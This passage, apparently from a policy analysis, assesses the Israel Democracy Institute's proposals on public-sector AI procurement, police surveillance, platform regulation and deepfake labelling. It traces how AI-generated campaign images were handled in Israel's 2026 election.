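Shwartz Altshuler and Perl expect the main objection to be bureaucracy. Three rounds of checks involving several agencies could slow purchases that would benefit the public. They answer that any form of control causes delays, and that stopping a system after paying for it is worse. When the attorney general froze Pegasus, law enforcement officials complained that they were struggling to deal with threats. Shwartz Altshuler and Perl would also set short, strict deadlines for the questionnaire and the forum. They expect agencies to cooperate, if only to stay relevant and avoid scandals.

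This is a reasonable answer for spyware but a weaker one for the many minor purchases that would never have caused a scandal. Each would need at least a questionnaire and a research review. The paper gives no estimate of the staff time this would take, and a small municipality may have nobody able to write the review.

Their answer on secrecy is less complete. They argue that police secrecy was excessive, and suspect that some of it served to hide the lack of records and testing. The Dutch example partly supports them. But police have some methods that criminals could evade if they knew about them, and the guide does not explain how outside experts would examine a classified tool. Forum members would even be free to report what they learned to their own ministries, which is probably the first thing police would object to.

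### Has anyone used it?

In December 2024 IDI published the questionnaire separately, so that officials could download it without the guide. The page, by Shwartz Altshuler (2024), does not name any public body that uses the questionnaire.

The best evidence on what public bodies do comes from *2026 Parallel Audit on AI Questionnaire* by Israel's State Comptroller (2026), the official who audits the government. The Comptroller surveyed 70 ministries, hospitals, cities and other bodies on their use of AI as of December 2025. The report calls for common government rules on ethics, procurement and measurement. This resembles what IDI wants, but the report does not mention IDI or its guide, so it is not evidence that IDI influenced the recommendations.

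The results suggest that the guide's concerns are justified. About a third of the bodies had no internal procedures for using AI tools, and about 40% did not systematically measure what their projects achieved. When asked about the main risks, 74% named information security, while only 7% to 12% named problems of transparency, fairness or public trust. Of those that answered a question about chatbots and similar systems, 39% did not tell people in advance that they were dealing with a machine. In 2022, IDI had wanted the law to require this disclosure. These are the bodies' own answers, so actual practice may be worse.

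The Comptroller also found that 68% of the 144 reported projects were still in development or at the pilot stage, so checks before deployment could still affect them. But more of the bodies wanted a dedicated budget (about 80%) or more flexible procurement (58%) than legal support (26%), so it will be hard to persuade them to accept a proposal that adds steps to procurement.

### Police surveillance powers

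Successive governments have tried to give the police more power to use face recognition. In May 2022, under the coalition that preceded Netanyahu's return, ministers approved a draft bill that would allow police to identify people in real time with fixed and portable cameras. The bill would also have let police pass the data to the Shin Bet and military intelligence, according to law.co.il's *Israeli Ministerial Committee for Legislation Authorizes Police use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The Dutch police rules in IDI's guide excluded this kind of live identification.

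In September 2023 a ministerial committee of Netanyahu's government backed a bill to allow live face recognition in public places for criminal investigations, as reported in Biometric Update's *Proposal for Israeli police use of live public facial recognition*. The bill came from the justice minister, Yariv Levin, and the national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir. Opposition politicians objected that it would harm privacy and democracy, according to The Media Line's *Israeli Ministerial Committee Greenlights Facial Recognition Cameras in Public Spaces*. Shwartz Altshuler called the bill "as horrible and dangerous as it sounds", in a post quoted by Maki, Israel's communist party. IDI had submitted a legal opinion on the proposal that February. The Knesset still had to pass the bill. A separate bill, then awaiting its final votes, would retroactively legalise Hawk-Eye, a police system that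 tracks number plates.

In August 2023, the government set up a commission of inquiry into spyware, headed by a retired judge. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel and Michael Birnhack, a law professor, also petitioned the High Court over the police's use of spyware. When the guide came out in mid-2024, the commission was still at work and use of the system was still frozen. The freeze followed Calcalist's reporting, and IDI does not claim credit for it.

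### The data-sharing decision

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) claims credit for an earlier government decision to increase "interoperability", the ability of public bodies' systems to exchange data. In an undated press release, IDI and two partners welcomed the decision and said it was "rooted in joint research" by the three organisations. A team then turned the research into a work plan, which it presented at IDI's economic conference in May 2016. The team's leaders included the deputy accountant general, a deputy attorney general and the head of Digital Israel, the government's digital programme.

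This claim is much more specific than anything IDI has said about the guide, because it identifies the officials who worked on the plan by their posts. But it comes only from the organisations that did the research, and the release is inconsistent about who they were. Its headline names the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency, while its text names the Israel Innovation Institute. Endorsement by a state agency would come closer to official confirmation. A government decision or work plan that credited the research would confirm the claim.

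If the claim is right, this proposal probably did better because senior officials helped to write it and it gave public bodies new tools they could choose to use. The 2024 guide instead proposes extra checks on tools that the same kind of officials already want to buy.

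## Platforms and AI in elections

Online platforms are usually not liable for what their users post. This rule, called platform immunity, lets a site carry millions of posts without checking each one in advance. It also means a platform can profit from the attention that false or illegal posts attract and has little legal reason to limit their spread. Proposal 51, IDI's outline for regulating social networks in Israel, would grant immunity only to platforms that carry out certain duties.

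The outline draws on the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under the Act, a platform loses its immunity for an illegal post if it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. The Act separately requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post, and to let users appeal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections. The European Commission can fine these large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But a platform that neglects these duties faces a fine and keeps its immunity. Making immunity depend on the duties would be a harsher penalty, because people could then sue the platform over its users' posts.

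The free-speech objection is that a platform afraid of losing its immunity will delete lawful posts. Ministers who control the regulator might also use it against their critics. The Israel Democracy Institute (2026) addressed similar concerns in an opinion on an elections bill, which it sent to the Knesset's constitution committee in June. The institute favours disclosure duties because they tell voters who is behind an advertisement without restricting what it says. It also wants sensitive decisions to go to the chair of the Central Elections Committee, the body that runs national elections. The chair is a Supreme Court justice, whereas the full committee is political and the outgoing coalition usually has a majority on it.

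Both answers are weaker for a permanent platform regulator. Disclosure does little about posts that are illegal in themselves, such as incitement to violence. A judge who serves for one election is also easier to shield from politics than an agency whose head and budget depend on ministers.

### Warnings before the 2026 election

Israel held its first national election in four years on 27 October 2026. Some months earlier, Shwartz Altshuler described the dangers in *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI Will Test the Integrity of Democracy*. She imagines a voice message from a friend warning of violence at the polling stations, a video in which the committee's chair postpones the vote, and realistic footage of hackers changing the results. Foreign and domestic actors could use such material to keep people at home or make them doubt the outcome.

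She argues that AI makes this easier in several ways. A campaign can produce dozens of versions of one message, which makes the coordination harder for automated systems to detect. It can also tailor messages to one person's fears or hopes. Israelis now ask chatbots to check facts and help them form opinions, which gives political actors a reason to try to bias the chatbots' answers. And once voters know that anything can be faked, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend.

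The article is less careful about emotion detection. It assumes that AI can infer emotional states from a photograph of a face, although IDI's 2022 opinion on AI policy had listed this technology among those too immature to trust.

Shwartz Altshuler offers little remedy for the threats she lists. She points out that the Knesset Elections Law forbids influencing voters with curses, boycotts and amulets, and calls for modern equivalents of these bans, but does not say what they should be. She had been just as pessimistic about the existing rules in Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election* (2025), where she said most AI campaign tools fell into a legal "grey area". A prominent strategist had told her that campaigns win first and find out afterwards whether they broke the law.

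### The Bennett–Lapid image

On 22 January 2026, the leaders of four Arab parties signed a commitment to work towards running together again as the Joint List, and cameras filmed them celebrating. Shortly afterwards, Likud's official X account posted a fabricated picture based on the event. It showed the former prime minister Naftali Bennett and the opposition leader Yair Lapid hand in hand with the Arab leaders, under the caption "Coalition of the Servants". Bennett's party filed a police complaint the following Monday, according to The Jerusalem Post. The picture was still online when The Jewish Chronicle reported the complaint.

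IDI responded within days with *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*. IDI doubted that the Knesset could still pass a labelling law before the election, and argued that voters could not tell from a general "made with AI" label whether the people or only the background were fake. It wanted an immediate rule against using any AI-generated portrayal of a political rival as election propaganda. It based this on Section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law of 1959, which forbids parties from interfering unfairly with each other's campaigns.

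The committee's chair, Justice Noam Sohlberg, dismissed the first petition because Bennett's side had not notified Likud beforehand. He granted a second on 12 February, when the picture had been public for three weeks. He ordered Likud to remove it from all its accounts and, Israel National News reported, to pay 8,500 shekels towards the petitioners' costs.

The ruling shows that the old law could already be applied to deceptive images. According to the law firm S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, Sohlberg found that the picture broke Section 13 regardless of how Likud had made it, partly because it looked authentic. A clear and visible notice that it was not real might have changed the result. Sohlberg refused to order a published correction because the petitioners had waited a week and a correction could have publicized the false claim again. He left the question of compulsory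 AI labels to the Knesset.

Nobody had given Sohlberg any evidence that Likud used AI, and the picture could have been made with ordinary editing software. IDI's proposed rule applied only to AI-generated portrayals, so it might not have covered the Likud picture that prompted it.

### Would IDI's ban have worked?

Satire is the clearest problem for the ban. Ynet reported that when Bennett and Lapid were about to join forces, Likud posted an AI-generated picture of Mansour Abbas, who leads the Arab party Ra'am, driving a car with the two men as small children. The message was the same as in January, that Bennett and Lapid would depend on Arab parties, but no reasonable voter would take the picture for a photograph. IDI's ban covered "any materials" that portray rivals with AI, so it would have forbidden this cartoon but allowed a hand-drawn version. A rule against deception would avoid that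 result. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post distinguished deception from satire, which it argued should remain lawful.

Labelled images are a harder case. In June, Bezalel Smotrich's Religious Zionism party published an AI video of Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who led the opposition party Yashar!, shaking hands with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and posing with Mansour Abbas. A Palestinian flag then replaced an Israeli one, according to The Jerusalem Post. A caption noted the use of AI, but Sohlberg ordered Smotrich to remove the video because it showed political ties that did not exist and because, as Israel National News reported, Facebook's display made users unlikely to notice the caption consistently.

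This ruling supports IDI's doubts about labels, but it also weakens the case for a separate ban, since Section 13 was enough to remove the video. A ban would mainly have saved time, because petitioners would no longer have to show that a particular video was likely to deceive. But they might have to prove that its makers used AI, which could take just as long.

IDI's January article calls a party's flattering images of its own candidate "deeply problematic" but proposes banning only portrayals of others. The committee had to consider such a video in July, when Eisenkot posted one and Likud petitioned against it. In the film, which runs just over two minutes, he walks past mostly AI-generated scenes of soldiers in combat, a military ceremony and soldiers bringing bad news to a family's door.

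In an August decision, Sohlberg (2026) ordered Eisenkot to remove the film because it showed army uniforms, not because it deceived anyone. Section 2A of the propaganda law forbids campaigns to use the assets of public bodies, including intangible ones, and Sohlberg held that the uniforms were such an asset. Eisenkot argued that the film gave him no unfair advantage because AI is equally available to every candidate. Sohlberg answered that the law also protects the army's non-political character, and that actors in uniform would have raised the same problem. A flattering AI film without soldiers would probably have passed this test.

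### From a ban to a label

By June IDI had moved from calling for a ban to supporting labels. The elections bill before the Knesset now included a duty to label digitally made campaign material. In its opinion, IDI called such a duty essential, at least for parties and candidates during an election, and stressed that labels neither prohibit AI nor limit what a campaign may say. It did not repeat its January call for a ban.

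IDI mainly argued that voters cannot reliably spot synthetic content on their own. It cited a 2025 study in which people identified AI-generated images correctly 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. In another study, participants caught only about 73% of fake audio clips, even after researchers had warned them and given them examples. IDI expected people to do worse when scrolling through a busy feed or a family WhatsApp group.

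The opinion also cites research that found labels do not necessarily make a message less persuasive. IDI replies that labels are meant to inform voters, whatever they then decide. This is a fair answer, but it limits what people should expect from a labelling law, since a voter may learn that a handshake never happened and still think the two politicians are allies.

Most of IDI's criticism concerned the bill's wording. The bill covered content made by "digital means", which IDI thought broad enough to include a Word document. IDI wanted the bill to name AI systems instead and to exempt routine work such as translation, noise removal and small lighting corrections. Campaigns would have to label a swapped face, an invented event or a change to what someone had said. IDI also wanted to limit the labelling duty to advertisements by parties, candidates and connected organisations, and to paid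 content, so that ordinary users who shared a post would not break the law by accident.

The Knesset passed the law in July as a temporary measure that expires a year after election day, according to Israel National News. *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the detailed rules the committee published on 26 July. Videos must show the notice throughout, in lettering at least 5% of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater. Audio must include a spoken notice at the beginning and end. The rules provide one symbol for content made wholly or mostly by digital means and another for materially altered content.

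IDI claims credit for the law. *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* (2026), its brochure, says IDI "secured" the labelling requirement in the bill and "prompted" the committee to set up a team to monitor digital campaigning. The first claim conflicts with, or at least omits, Israel National News's report that the committee itself initiated the law. The committee's rules also kept "digital means", the term IDI had most wanted to replace.

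Some details do match those in an appendix to IDI's opinion, which had suggested separate marks for generated and altered content, a mark that stays on screen for the whole video, and a spoken notice at the start of audio. However, IDI said it took inspiration from new EU guidance and Israeli broadcasting rules, and the committee could have used the same sources. A private bill by Eitan Ginzburg, a Knesset member who also sat on the committee, is an even closer match, with a labelling clause that is almost word for word the text IDI proposed. One probably drew on the other, but a private member's bill is not a state decision, and the Knesset enacted different wording. These similarities therefore do not establish that IDI influenced state decisions.

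IDI had argued somewhat earlier for another part of the bill, which extended the ban on anonymous election advertising. Since 2022 the propaganda law had required advertisers to identify themselves during the 90 days before an election. The bill applied this duty all year to advertisements by candidates and organisations connected to them. IDI had recommended the principle in 2015 and wanted it to cover other paid content too. But a public committee on election propaganda also recommended it in 2017, so IDI is only one possible source of the idea.

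### Were the warnings borne out?

An Open University project checked politicians' and parties' posts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok from 28 July. In the first weeks it found AI in 1,097 of 8,611 posts, or 12.7%, according to Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting*. Likud politicians published 70% of the AI posts, partly because candidates in the party's coming primaries wanted cheap publicity. On the busiest day, almost a fifth of posts used AI.

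These figures are a poor measure of deception because the project counted any AI component, including a jingle or, as in one of Netanyahu's posts, AI-made graphics added to a real interview. Anat Ben-David, who leads the project, said most of the content mixed real and artificial material. This supports IDI's point in January that a general label leaves voters unsure which part is fake.

The Bennett–Lapid picture and the Smotrich video were the kind of fabrication IDI had warned about, and both came from parties in the governing coalition. IDI's brochure also describes two foreign influence operations that came to light in late 2025. One used AI-generated content and fictitious Arab Israeli organisations to attract tens of thousands of followers. The other reached thousands of conservative Jewish Israelis through fake religious and lifestyle communities. The brochure cites a State Comptroller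 audit that found Israel had no national policy or designated body to lead the response to such campaigns.

There is much less evidence that any of this changed votes. The Open University project measured what politicians posted but did not test how voters reacted. IDI's opinion cites experiments in which AI-written messages and conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views, but an experiment cannot show what happened in a campaign where voters were hearing from many sides. Turnout was 77.9%, which gives no sign of large-scale voter suppression, although a local effect might not be visible in a national figure.

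Likud came first with 27 of the 120 seats and Yashar! second with 21. IBTimes UK's *Netanyahu Faces Election Deadlock as Eisenkot Calls for His Exit* (2026) reported that Netanyahu was ahead but short of a majority. Bennett and Lapid's joint list, Together, won 12 seats. The January picture repeated an accusation that Likud was also making openly, so Together's result should not be blamed on the picture.

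The warning about trust in the results came closest to being right. Netanyahu and his supporters repeatedly claimed, without evidence, that Arab-led parties had "stolen" the election, possibly with foreign help, according to Euronews' *Israel's election commission says no fraud found in last week's vote* (2026). Ettinger (2026) reported in *Israel election audit finds no evidence of vote tampering* that the committee reviewed 9,069 polling stations, about three quarters of the regular ones, and found no sign of altered results. The committee approved the results on 4 November by 15 votes to two, but 14 members abstained, according to Baruch's *Election results approved despite fears of interference* (2026).

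The Shin Bet opened an investigation into suspected election bribery and foreign interference. The press reported allegations of money from Qatar, which Qatar denied, and the committee called that day's reports unfounded, according to Ynet's *Israel election results unaffected by foreign interference probe, committee says* (2026). The reported suspicion concerned payments, not AI content. IDI's brochure had separately warned that unfounded fraud claims could undermine confidence in the result. As it turned out, a prime minister could create that danger with ordinary statements, without deepfakes or chatbots.

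### Platform design and child safety

Platforms set some election rules of their own. According to The Jerusalem Post, TikTok required labels on realistic AI content and said it would remove misleading fabrications even if labelled. Sohlberg reached a similar position in the Smotrich case. But voluntary rules work only as well as companies apply them, and IDI's January article cites studies in which major platforms properly labelled fewer than a third of AI-generated images and videos.

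The Smotrich case also showed that a platform's layout can make a label ineffective. Israel's labelling law puts the duty on whoever publishes the election material, but a campaign has limited control over how Facebook displays a caption. Proposal 51 is better suited to this problem because it places duties on the platform itself.

Shwartz Altshuler makes a similar argument about children in a 2026 article on Meta's child-safety settlement in the United States, where she calls for rules on how companies design their platforms. Such rules can cover features like endless scrolling, notifications and video recommendations. They avoid part of the free-speech objection because a regulator can order a company to switch off autoplay for children, or to keep an AI label visible, without deciding whether a post is true.
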